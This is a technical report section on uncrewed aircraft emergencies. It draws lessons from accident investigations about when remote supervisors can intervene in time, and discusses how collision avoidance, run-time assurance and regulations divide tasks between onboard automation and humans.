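When one fault affects a whole fleet that can still hover, the supervisor can clear most of the queue with a single order to hold position. The supervisor then has to deal separately with any drone that cannot hold safely, such as one with a low battery.

A fleet-wide command cannot save the first drone that loses a rotor at 30 m. But if a software update sent to the whole fleet that morning might have caused the failure, the supervisor can use the command to land the other drones before they fail too.

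## Accidents in which operators acted late or wrongly

Accident reports show how people responded to real emergencies, which they usually did not expect. An intervention can fail in four ways:

- Too late: the operator chooses a suitable action after the time budget has run out.
- Wrong action in time: the operator acts soon enough, but the action causes the loss or does nothing to prevent it.
- Command not delivered: the operator sends a suitable command, but it does not reach the aircraft or has no effect.
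- No useful action: nothing the operator could do after the emergency began would save the aircraft.

Some accidents fit more than one category, because a first mistake often uses up the time needed to correct it.

### Too late

On 9 November 2024, the French Navy lost a Schiebel Camcopter S-100, a small uncrewed helicopter, during a night training flight from the assault ship *Dixmude*. BEA-É, which investigates accidents to French state aircraft, published its findings in March 2026, and Aerossurance's *Schiebel Camcopter S-100 Water Impact (475, French Navy)* summarises them.

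The operators noticed a high engine temperature while the helicopter was hovering, and flew a circuit to let the engine cool. But the belt that drove the engine's cooling fan had jumped off a pulley, so the temperature kept rising. The ground station recorded the sequence from the third take-off:

| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 seconds | Temperature reaches 125°C, the level that triggers a warning |
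| 40 seconds | Temperature reaches its maximum limit of 135°C |
| 1 minute 55 seconds | Engine speed begins to fluctuate |
| 2 minutes 50 seconds | Temperature reaches 160°C, the most the sensor can measure |
| 3 minutes 40 seconds | Engine reaches its power limit and its speed drops |

The helicopter's commander, who was on the flight deck, announced an emergency return to the ship. The helicopter's right side was glowing as it approached. It then lost height and fell into the sea.

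The engine lost speed more than three minutes after the temperature reached the warning level. An immediate landing would probably have saved the helicopter, which was flying close to the ship. The circuit would have been sensible if the engine had been hot only from working hard in hot weather, as it had been earlier in the flight. BEA-É recommended that Schiebel reassess the urgency of its handbook procedure for an overheating engine, so the procedure may have contributed to the crew's delay.

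A pilot can also lose time by waiting for an automatic function that no longer works. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes an earlier accident in which a DJI Matrice M600, a large multirotor drone, reverted to manual flight after a compass error. By the time the pilot realised the drone was not responding to the "return to home" command, it was out of sight. It drifted with the wind, hit the roof of a house and fell into a garden. The AAIB recommended that commercial operators routinely practise emergencies and that their pilots stay competent at manual flying. A supervisor who only selects routes would have the same problem if the aircraft reverted to manual control.

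### Wrong actions taken in time

#### The Predator B near Nogales

The Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 lost engine power because of how its pilot responded to a different fault. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the same lever had a different function on each. On the flight console, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stayed in the middle.

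The accident developed as follows:

1. The pilot's console froze. The pilot's first response was to phone an instructor in another building.
2. The pilot switched control to the camera console without using the checklist, which would have said to move its lever forward first.
3. The lever was in the middle position, so the switch closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.
4. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console was not showing engine data.
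5. The aircraft, now running on its battery, switched off its satellite link and transponder to save power.
6. The pilot started the lost-link procedure. The aircraft began to follow its preprogrammed route, but without an engine it sank below the line of sight of the ground station's radio.
7. The crew could not restore contact, and the aircraft glided into the ground within 100 yards (91 m) of a house. Nobody was injured.

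The aircraft's assigned airspace began at 14,000 feet (4,300 m), so the glide probably lasted several minutes. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. But the time available to do so ended before the crash, when the aircraft sank out of radio contact. Sending it on its lost-link route took time and did not address the fault.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom the agency's rules required in the ground station. It also named several contributing factors. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the accident, and staff had restarted the equipment each time without finding the cause. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B.

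Just over three months later, another pilot shut off an engine by mistake. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, a contractor on a training flight at Creech Air Force Base, Nevada, meant to retract the landing gear of an MQ-1 Predator but pressed the wrong switch. The aircraft crashed, causing about $1.4 million in damage.

#### The Watchkeeper at Aberporth

The Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that can land automatically. On 13 June 2018, one of them, WK050, touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, and veered to the right. Its computer did not register the touchdown, so as the drone neared the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing and increased engine power, and the drone began to climb.

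The pilot of a Watchkeeper drone cut its engine 40 feet (12 m) above the ground near Aberporth. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 m beyond its landing point. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted investigation report after a freedom-of-information request. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes the report's main conclusions that the engine cut caused the accident and that, if the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its climb and could have made another approach.

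The pilot acted quickly, so a shorter takeover time would not have helped. Cutting the engine might have been reasonable a few seconds earlier, while the drone was still rolling towards the end of the runway. The pilot may have been reacting as if the drone were still on the ground, when it was already flying again. The software had earlier made the opposite error, treating the drone as airborne when it was on the ground.

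In two earlier Watchkeeper crashes, the crews had switched off the automatic abort. According to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, the crew of WK031 worried that the laser altimeter might give poor readings over a wet runway and trigger an unnecessary abort. They selected an override that disabled every automatic abort. In turbulence, the computer then wrongly registered a touchdown during the approach, and the software could no longer abort the landing.

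The crew of WK006 had used the same override, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). On final approach, the drone's software registered a touchdown followed by a bounce, which would normally have made the drone abort the landing and try again.

These crews made their decisions before the emergency, when they had time to think. In trying to prevent one kind of automation failure, they removed the protection against another. The defence publication Janes reports that, after two further Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, the former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority criticised the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for giving crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

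### A command that had no effect

The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95 kg quadcopter, built as a smaller version of a planned racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019, a remote pilot was demonstrating it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. About 65 seconds after take-off, it levelled off during a turn without a command from the pilot.

The pilot realised that control was lost and immediately told a colleague, who was standing alongside with the emergency cutoff. The colleague tried to cut power to the motors, but the cutoff did not work. The pilot told the guests to take cover.

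The flight controller was designed to level the aircraft and hold the last throttle setting if it lost the radio signal. The aircraft was climbing when the signal was lost, so it continued to climb, at first by about 2,000 feet (600 m) a minute. After just over four minutes it reached roughly 8,000 feet (2,400 m), in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick Airport. As its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses. Nobody was injured.

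The AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control. The cutoff had worked in a check before take-off, but the operator had not tested its range around the display area. The cutoff also used a one-way radio connection, so the crew could not tell whether it still worked until they needed it. The electronics of both the cutoff and the flight controller failed an inspection of their workmanship.

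Even a working cutoff might not have kept the aircraft inside its safety zone. Once the motors stopped, an aircraft flying at the permitted 11 m/s and a height of 20 m would travel another 22 m in the 2 seconds it took to fall. The AAIB calculated that once the aircraft reached the edge of the display area, the crew would have had 2.1 seconds to respond for it to land inside the zone, and 4.8 seconds to be sure it missed the guests' viewing platform.

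Within 2.1 seconds, the pilot had to recognise the problem and tell the colleague, who then had to enter a command on a laptop. They were unlikely to do all this in time. The aircraft also reached 25 metres per second at times, well above its limit. At that speed, it would have overshot the zone even if the crew had responded instantly.

A remote crew that can still terminate a flight can choose where the aircraft comes down. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) describes a fixed-wing drone that left its permitted area over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025 because of a fault in its navigation module. The crew lost command and control, and terminated the flight only after confirming that the drone was over a safe area. They lost the drone but kept some control over the danger to people on the ground.

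### No useful action

The French Navy had lost another S-100 two years before the *Dixmude* accident. BEA-É's *Rapport d'enquête de sécurité M-2022-23-A* (2023) reconstructs the flight of 3 November 2022 over the Gulf of Guinea. The crew consisted of three qualified remote pilots.

At 16:16, the helicopter was flying back to its ship at 1,700 feet (520 m), about 8 nautical miles (15 km) away. Its engine speed briefly fell from 7,100 to 5,600 revolutions per minute, and one of the alarms indicated that the engine's electronic control unit had reset. The engine recovered, the alarms cleared, and the crew decided to bring the helicopter back and land it.

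At 16:20 the engine stopped for good. The pilot switched to manual control and tried to descend in autorotation, but the helicopter came down in the sea in less than a minute. It had no emergency floats and sank.

The 2022 crew had four minutes' warning, but the ship was the closest place to land. To reach it in that time, the helicopter would have had to average 120 knots, leaving no time for the approach and landing. Even a perfect autorotation would have ended in the water. The S-100 lost in 2024 had emergency floats, and the Navy recovered it within 40 minutes. The floats therefore made more difference than anything the 2022 crew could have done after the engine stopped.

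The VX4 crash, with its damaged wiring, and the Joby crash, in which the aircraft broke up, probably belong in this category too.

In a more recent accident, an Amazon delivery drone came down on a garage roof in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026, without injuring anyone on the ground (Carmody, 2026, *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*). Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026) reports that the drone had struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating. Until they publish their findings, the cause of the accident and whether a supervisor had time to help remain unclear.

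### Aircraft that crews saved

On 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5, a fixed-wing drone with a maximum weight of 180 kg, was circling Lydd Airport in southern England before landing. Both engines stopped at the same time, and the drone could not restart them in the air. AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021) describes how the crew landed the drone without damage.

Four people were in the ground station. Another pilot, called the external pilot, stood beside the runway with a separate radio controller, ready to take over for the landing. This pilot saw the nose drop more than usual and noticed that the engines had gone quiet. Moving the throttles had no effect. The external pilot began to level the wings 17 seconds after the engines received the command to stop, switched to an assisted manual mode 11 seconds later, and glided the drone to the runway.

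Nobody in the ground station reported seeing or hearing an alarm. The people there first noticed a problem when the drone left its expected track, which happened because the external pilot was already flying it. They then saw that it was low and that both engines showed zero revolutions per minute. The mission commander told a colleague to ask the external pilot to take over, unaware that the pilot had already done so.

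The AAIB called it fortunate that the failure occurred when the external pilot could see the drone clearly. The pilot was trained for the task and expected to take control, but still needed 17 seconds to make a first steering input. The four people who relied on screens were slower, although they had only one aircraft to watch. The case shows that a remote crew can save an aircraft after a complete loss of power, but it is poor evidence that a supervisor in a distant control room could do the same.

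The engines had probably stopped because electrical interference corrupted a radio signal. The drone received 50 values a second for its ignition switch, and a single wrong value was enough to shut down both engines. After a similar shutdown on the ground six months earlier, the manufacturer had developed software that required ten "off" commands in a row, which takes only a fifth of a second, but had not yet installed it on this drone.

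In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew flying an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, accidentally cut off its fuel while switching consoles, much as the Nogales pilot did two years later. The crew saved the aircraft by restarting the engine using only a ground station. Their success supports the NTSB's view that the Nogales pilot could have taken useful action.

### What the statistics measure

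There are few direct estimates of how often operators cause accidents. The AAIB's Airspeeder report cites a survey published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, in which 26% of drone owners had lost a drone. Pilot error accounted for a quarter of the losses, and battery loss, a poor signal or a technical failure for 51%.

These figures rely on the owners' explanations and cover lost drones, not accidents. The categories also overlap. A battery may run out because the pilot planned the flight badly, and a pilot may press the wrong button because the controller is confusing. Most owners probably fly small drones by hand, so the 25% is weak evidence about supervisors of automated fleets.

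Other figures measure something narrower or broader than operator error. Williams's shares for military drones count only accidents to which missing sensory information contributed, which is only one reason operators fail. In one AAIB bulletin from 2020, five of the seven investigations of uncrewed aircraft involved a loss of control that led to a crash or a fly-away, but that count includes equipment failures as well as pilot mistakes.

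Counts of fleet losses also combine operator error with technical problems. UAS Vision reports that crashes in mid Wales had wrecked five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers. One was lost because its crew cut the engine, but investigators found significant problems with the flight-control system and cold-weather capability in the two crashes of 2017.

### Why accident reports give a distorted picture

Successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation. Suppose 100 drones lose engine power and their supervisors save 90. Investigators examine the ten that crash and find that the supervisor failed in every case. If the supervisors had saved just ten, the reports would still describe only failures. To calculate a success rate, researchers would need to know about all 100 emergencies.

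Successes by operators and by automation are easy to miss. The Coast Guard's successful restart, for example, appears in a footnote to the NTSB's letter about Nogales. If the WK050 pilot had left the engine running, the drone would have climbed away, and the landing might have been recorded only in a maintenance log.

Operators in older accidents also had more manual control than a modern supervisor has. Someone who can only tell a drone to hold, divert or land cannot cut off its fuel by leaving a lever in the wrong place. But automation allows other errors, such as interrupting an automatic climb or disabling a protection that turns out to be needed. The crews in the most detailed reports were also responsible for only one aircraft at a time, so their accidents cannot be used to estimate how often an aircraft would be lost while its supervisor was busy with another.

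Design faults can cause accidents that are attributed to human error. Two crews accidentally cut off the fuel while switching between similar consoles, which suggests that the console design made the mistake more likely. After the Nogales accident, the NTSB's first recommendation was to modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. Engineers had already proposed blocking the change from one console to the other when their levers did not match.

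The pilot's mistake still mattered, because the checklist was available at the console and following it would have prevented the shutdown. Nogales would count mainly as pilot error in a database that records only the probable cause, but a database of all contributing factors would also include the design, maintenance and training. The share of accidents blamed on operators can therefore vary with the recording method, even if operators perform equally well.

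Investigators also have incomplete records of what operators knew and when. The Tekever ground station did not record its alarms, so the AAIB could not check whether one had sounded. At Nogales, nobody recorded the conversations in the ground station or the later phone calls. The Airspeeder's operator first told the Civil Aviation Authority that the crew had deliberately not used the cutoff because the aircraft was over the crowd. Its chief pilot later confirmed that the crew had in fact tried the cutoff without success.

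## Giving time-critical emergencies to onboard automation

Some of the aircraft in these accident reports became unrecoverable within seconds. Others crashed because a person interfered with automation that was working. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of emergency, whether the supervisor or the onboard automation acts first.

### The allocation rule

If a supervisor cannot reliably send the right command within the time budget, the aircraft has to act first. People still shape the outcome before and after the aircraft acts. Engineers design the response, the operator sets its limits (such as areas the aircraft may not enter), someone authorises the flight within those limits, and the supervisor deals with what follows.

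In the earlier example of a catastrophic malfunction that happens once in 100,000 flight hours, a supervisor needed a time budget of 51 seconds to be an adequate safeguard. Of the nine emergencies compared, only the slowly draining battery allows that much time.

A similar principle already exists for traffic conflicts. *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* (Scheff, 2018) reviewed more than 100 regulatory and guidance documents for NASA. One requirement, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, is that a system that lets the pilot intervene in an automatic avoidance manoeuvre must give a warning early enough for the pilot to notice it, choose a response and start it, and for the link to carry messages both ways. If the sensors cannot give that much warning, the design cannot depend on the pilot.

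| Emergency | What the aircraft does first | What remains for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor failure in hover | Rebalances the other rotors | Choose a landing site, check the rest of the fleet |
| Traffic detected late | Climbs, descends or turns | Tell the controller, agree the return to course |
| All power lost in cruise | Glides towards a stored landing site | Change the site if it is occupied |
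| Lost link | Follows its stored procedure | Tell the controller, clear the landing area |
| Battery draining slowly | Proposes a landing site | Accept it or choose another |

In slower emergencies, the aircraft can wait for the supervisor's answer and act by itself if none comes. Suppose it has 40 seconds before it must turn towards a landing site, and needs 1 second to start the turn. The software can give the supervisor 35 seconds to choose and still have a 4-second margin.

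The rule does not guarantee that the automation will succeed. If neither a person nor the software can respond reliably, the designer has to change the aircraft or the operator has to avoid the situation. For example, an air taxi that cannot hover after losing one of its two power buses needs a different electrical system, regardless of who supervises it.

### Automatic collision avoidance

ACAS Xu chooses its resolution advisories from tables that engineers calculate in advance. As Stroeve and colleagues explain, an optimisation program assigns penalties to manoeuvres and to the outcomes of simulated encounters. It then works backwards to find the value of each action in each situation, allowing for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is and what it will do. Calculating climbs and turns together would take too much computing, so the system has separate tables for the two, totalling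 5 gigabytes.

In flight, the system combines radar and radio measurements to estimate the other aircraft's position and speed, then looks up the best action in its tables. It also applies some rules that are not in the tables. If both aircraft have compatible systems, it ensures that their advisories point in opposite directions, and near the ground it does not advise a descent. A typical first advisory calls for a climb of 1,000 feet (300 m) per minute instead of the 1,500 feet (460 m) expected of an airliner, because many drones climb more slowly.

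The advisory can go to the pilot, the autopilot or both. Automatic execution, in Scheff's breakdown, has six steps:

1. The avoidance system receives the advisory.
2. It shows the remote pilot the manoeuvre it is about to fly.
3. It allows time for the pilot to intervene, if there is any.
4. It sends commands to the flight controls.
5. It lets the pilot monitor the manoeuvre.
6. It reports when the manoeuvre is complete.

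Draft US requirements described in Scheff's review gave the aircraft at most 5 seconds to execute the manoeuvre. It then had to follow the advisory until the conflict ended, the pilot disengaged the function, the aircraft entered a region where advisories are switched off, or a more urgent alert, such as a stall warning, appeared.

Standards also allow a pilot five seconds, so an automatic system that used all of that time would gain little except consistency. Equipment can be much faster. In NASA flights of ACAS Xr, the version of the system for rotorcraft, software on a modified helicopter turned advisories into flight commands within 1 second (Rorie and Smith, 2024, *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*). At a closing speed of 270 knots, beginning the manoeuvre 4 seconds earlier means the aircraft are about 560 m further apart when it starts.

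The helicopter flew 12 of the 33 planned test encounters with automatic execution switched on. Pilots on board could cancel a manoeuvre by pressing a button or moving the controls, but they never overrode an advisory. In one encounter, the helicopter kept turning after the system withdrew its instruction to turn, and the pilot had to notice this. Engineers quickly identified a fix. The tests show that automatic execution works on a real aircraft, but 12 encounters are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

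Simulations by Stroeve and colleagues suggest that following advisories is effective even as a last resort. Drones whose pilots ignored all earlier guidance usually lost well clear, but those that then followed both vertical and horizontal advisories had no near mid-air collisions in the 72 encounters or in 720 runs with sensor errors. Drones that followed only the horizontal advisories had at least one near mid-air collision in the runs with sensor errors. An aircraft that can turn but not climb may therefore get less protection from the same system.

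After the conflict, the supervisor has time to take part again. Unlike the avoidance manoeuvre, the return to the original course needs a controller's approval. *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which five military drone pilots supervised an aircraft that also returned to course by itself. The pilots took 4 to 8 seconds to notice that the conflict was over and call the controller, and by then the aircraft had already begun to turn back. The researchers suggested that the aircraft wait for the pilot's approval, which adds little risk once the danger has passed.

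### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets in 2014, and the F-35 received it later. Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's consent because the pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from high acceleration.

Many times a second, the computer predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. The computer takes control only when the path touches the buffer. It then flies the recovery and gives control back to the pilot.

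A simplified calculation shows how late it can wait. A jet that dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 177 m of height every second. Gravity takes up about 1 g of the 5 g pull, so the jet follows an arc with a radius of roughly

r = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

and loses another r × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 m before it is level. With 1 second to roll and a buffer of 50 m, the recovery has to start about 690 m above the ground. If the system had to allow 5 seconds for a person to respond, the warning would have to come at almost 1,600 m, and many ordinary dives would set it off.

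The designers chose a late trigger because their priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot and to prevent collisions. Pilots would soon switch off a system that interrupted normal flying.

The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft repeatedly called "recover" over the radio, but the student did not respond in time, and Auto GCAS began the pull-up. The instructor was in a position similar to a remote supervisor's but could give only verbal commands. These saves are strong evidence that the system works in real dives, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of the dives in which it should have acted but did not.

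A small drone may be unable to climb over a ridge, so when NASA adapted the method to one, the software also considered escaping to the left or right. Air taxis would need sensors that detect obstacles in addition to a stored map, which may not include a new crane.

### Reallocating thrust after a rotor fails

A multirotor's flight computer constantly works out how much thrust each rotor should produce. Engineers write the problem as

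B × u = w

where u lists the thrusts of the rotors, and w contains the total lift and the three turning effects (roll, pitch and yaw) that the aircraft needs. Each column of the matrix B describes what one rotor contributes. If a rotor stops, the software removes its column and looks for a new u that gives the same w, without asking any rotor for more than its maximum thrust.

Suppose eight identical rotors sit in a ring and each produces 60% of its maximum thrust in a hover. Neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions so that their twisting effects cancel. The obvious remedy for a failed rotor is to switch off the one opposite, which keeps the aircraft level. But those two rotors spin in the same direction, so the other two that spin that way would have to double their thrust to 120% of the maximum, which is impossible. A better allocation exists:

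| Rotors | Thrust before the failure | Thrust after it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rotor | 60% | 0% |
| Four nearest rotors | 60% | 85% |
| Next two rotors | 60% | 35% |
| Opposite rotor | 60% | 70% |

The total thrust is unchanged, and the aircraft can stay level and keep its heading. No person could work this out and enter seven new values in the half second before the aircraft tips over.

The software also has to detect the failure quickly. At the rolling acceleration used earlier, 10 radians per second squared, the aircraft tilts by 3 degrees in 0.1 seconds and by 26 degrees in 0.3 seconds. The software can compare each motor's measured speed with the commanded speed, or infer the failure from an unexpected roll. Some controllers skip this step and tolerate a range of faults without identifying them, which avoids wrong diagnoses but prevents them from tailoring the response to the fault.

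If no allocation meets all the requirements, the software usually gives up control of heading first, as in the spinning four-rotor drone described earlier. The supervisor's task begins once the aircraft is stable. Four rotors at 85% have little reserve for gusts and may overheat, so the aircraft should land soon, and the supervisor may have minutes to choose where.

### Run-time assurance

Ground collision avoidance is an example of a method called run-time assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft most of the time, while a simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe region. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simpler, thoroughly tested controller. *GURU*, a 2026 paper from the AI company MSBAI, traces this method to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. If engineers prove that the monitor and the backup controller are safe, they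 do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe in every situation.

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to succeed. The drone in the earlier example flies towards a building at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to brake. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.1 seconds to switch, the drone may fly 4 metres further before it brakes. If the distance measurement can also be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor must be set to switch at a measured distance of 47 metres. The supervisor's deadline comes from the same reachability calculation, with the link delay and human response time in place of the 0.2 seconds.

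A sudden switch can be rough, and an aircraft near the boundary might switch back and forth. One remedy is to return control to the complex controller only once the aircraft is well inside the safe region. Another is to limit the controller's commands gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applied such a method, known as control barrier functions, to an F-16 research jet. For the drone, a simple version would be

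permitted speed = 0.25 × distance to the building

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The drone could fly at 20 metres per second until it was 80 m away, but only at 10 metres per second at 40 m. Following this limit never requires it to brake harder than 5 metres per second squared, which is the most it can do. The drawback is that the filter starts to interfere at 80 m instead of 47.

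Run-time assurance also requires a safe backup. A working multirotor can hover and an aeroplane can circle, but neither is safe for long if the battery is nearly empty, so the safe region has to shrink as the battery drains.

### Lost link, landing and parachutes

Simpler automatic responses already protect small drones. Ljungren and McLaughlin (2024), in *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)*, describe an FAA-funded project to let one operator supervise several drones. They decided in advance what each drone would do when a particular problem occurred:

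| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Problem with the command-and-control link | Return to a safe landing zone |
| Problem with satellite navigation | Land, using air pressure to measure height |
| Low battery | Return to a safe landing zone |
| Critically low battery | Make a controlled landing immediately |
| Edge of the permitted area | Stay inside |
| Nearby aircraft that broadcasts its position | Descend to a safe height |

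The safe height was below the usual height of crewed aircraft and about 30 feet (9 m) above local obstacles. In an emergency landing, the drone slowed before the last 10 feet (3 m) to reduce the risk of serious injury to anyone underneath. Slowing a 10 kg drone from 5 to 2 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 125 to 20 joules.

A fixed list can go wrong when two problems occur together. If a drone loses its link 8 km from its landing zone with enough charge for 6 km, returning will end in a forced landing on the way. The software should compare the charge with the distance before the drone turns back, and choose a closer site if necessary. Before the flight, the supervisor can check that the stored landing sites are still usable.

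A parachute needs a stricter trigger because nobody can reverse its release. Software might require both an extreme tilt and a rapid descent for 0.2 seconds, so that a single bad measurement does not release the parachute. An aircraft in free fall drops only 20 cm in that time. The software must also stop the propellers so that they do not cut the parachute's lines.

### Objections to letting the aircraft act first

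#### False activation

An automatic system may act when there is no emergency. According to FAA guidance cited in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), collision avoidance systems can issue false advisories, including when an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of an unnecessary action. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

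p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, F is the harm from acting unnecessarily and M is the harm from failing to act. If an unnecessary climb is one ten-thousandth as bad as a collision, the aircraft should climb even when the threat is very probably false. If an unnecessary parachute descent is a fifth as bad as a crash, the emergency must have at least a 1 in 6 chance of being real. Suppose real emergencies occur once in 100,000 flight hours. The parachute's false releases must then be rarer than one in 20,000 hours. A designer can therefore accept a sensitive trigger for a small turn but not for a parachute.

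#### Failures outside the design assumptions

One objection to relying on automation is that it responds only to situations its designers considered, whereas a person may improvise. This objection is stronger for slower emergencies, in which a supervisor could recognise that the automation has misidentified the situation. The VX4's rule for stopping a motor also supports the objection, but nobody could have improvised a remedy in the three seconds before the aircraft hit the ground. For failures this fast, it is more practical to test combinations of faults and choose rules that do less harm when an assumption is wrong.

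#### Faults shared by the automation and its monitor

A monitor offers little protection if it fails for the same reason as the controller. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If instead 1% of the dangerous commands come from a position error that also makes the monitor miss them, one gets through about every 90,000 hours.

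The guidance in Scheff's review therefore calls for independent systems and for checks on any data they share. Two copies of the same program are not independent, since both contain the same mistakes. A monitor with its own sensor, power supply and separately written software is more expensive, but the nominal reliability of a monitor without these is a poor guide to its actual reliability.

#### Conflict with a human override

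A person who can override automation can also stop it from preventing an accident. In 2002, collision avoidance systems on two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, and the collision killed 71 people. If both aircraft had responded automatically, one would have climbed while the other descended.

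Pilots sometimes have good reasons to disobey an avoidance system's advisories, though. In an earlier simulation that Rorie and Smith cite, pilots did not fully comply with up to 40% of advisories in some conditions, most often because the aircraft was close to terrain. Giving the system terrain data, as the rotorcraft version allows, removes that reason without relying on the pilot to override the system quickly.

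The five pilots in the 2019 simulation disliked being locked out while the automation was avoiding traffic. They had to click "Disengage" before they could change the manoeuvre, which four of them found too cumbersome. Rorie and colleagues suggested letting pilots enter new commands, with a confirmation prompt if a command contradicted the advisory.

A more serious problem arose once per run in the same simulation, when the display showed the automation as engaged although it had not started the manoeuvre. Pilots needed 6.5 seconds to notice, and the aircraft responded after about 15 seconds, compared with 6 seconds when pilots knew they had to act themselves. People who trust automation are thus slower to act than people who have no automation. Automatic systems need a prominent failure alert, and designers should not count the supervisor as a second safeguard against a silent failure.

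#### Learned components

Machine learning could help an aircraft recognise traffic or landing sites in camera pictures, but engineers cannot list every picture it will encounter. A learned component's own estimate of its confidence is least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, as *GURU* points out, and those are the conditions in which a check matters most. (The ACAS Xu tables are different, since engineers calculate them from an explicit model and can inspect each entry.)

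According to *GURU*, European and US aviation guidance and research on run-time assurance agree on placing a learned component behind an independent monitor, with hard limits and a person on the loop. MSBAI sells a system built this way. The paper notes that its sources range from draft standards to research papers and do not form a single certification process.

Monitoring works better for learned control than for learned perception. A monitor can reject a command to bank too steeply regardless of how the learned controller produced it, but it can detect that a learned camera system has missed an aircraft only if another sensor detects that aircraft. Until engineers can demonstrate how often such camera systems fail to detect objects, the systems must be paired with radar or another method of detection.

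### How rules divide the work

#### The proposed US rule

Part 108 would assign much of the immediate response to the aircraft. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would automatically avoid other aircraft that broadcast their positions, and operators would need procedures for lost communications. Flight coordinators would still have to intervene if necessary, and the FAA would assess flights with several drones case by case. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the proposal moves responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the operating company. This fits the allocation rule, since the company chooses the equipment and limits that determine how the aircraft responds in the first few seconds.

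Many operators object to the coordinator's limited role. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that coordinators would give high-level commands through simplified interfaces and could not fly the aircraft directly. Commenters argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots.

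A person could not take over in time after a rotor failure at 30 m, so removing manual control would not make that emergency more dangerous. Simplified controls would also prevent mistakes like the one at Nogales. The commenters have a stronger argument when the automation fails slowly. The DJI drone that reverted to manual flight after a compass error needed someone who could fly it. If coordinators cannot fly the aircraft, it must have another automatic mode that works without a compass, and the FAA would have to make sure that it has one.

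Aircraft that do not broadcast their positions leave a larger gap. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened part of the proposal for comment, explains that drones would have to detect such aircraft only in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the crewed aircraft would generally have to give way. But a pilot has a reasonable chance of seeing a drone 1 m across only within about 290 m, which is less than 4 seconds before a collision at a closing speed of 80 m/s. Without a suitable sensor, the drone would not detect the other aircraft, and its coordinator would not know about it either.

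CSIS recommends requiring drones to detect these aircraft wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting them, regardless of the population below. Some manufacturers consider even the proposed requirement too demanding and would rather have more crewed aircraft broadcast their positions. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed who should give way, so the final rule may differ from the proposal on this point. Ryan reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still under review on 3 December 2026.

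#### Europe and the developers

European rules address human intervention more directly. Regulation (EU) 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It prohibits such flights in its lowest-risk category, where operators need no authorisation. In the next category, an operator can apply to fly autonomously but must show who is responsible for each task during the flight. Europe therefore allows flights in which no human can intervene, subject to case-by-case assessment, whereas the US proposal would keep a coordinator who can intervene, but only through the automation.

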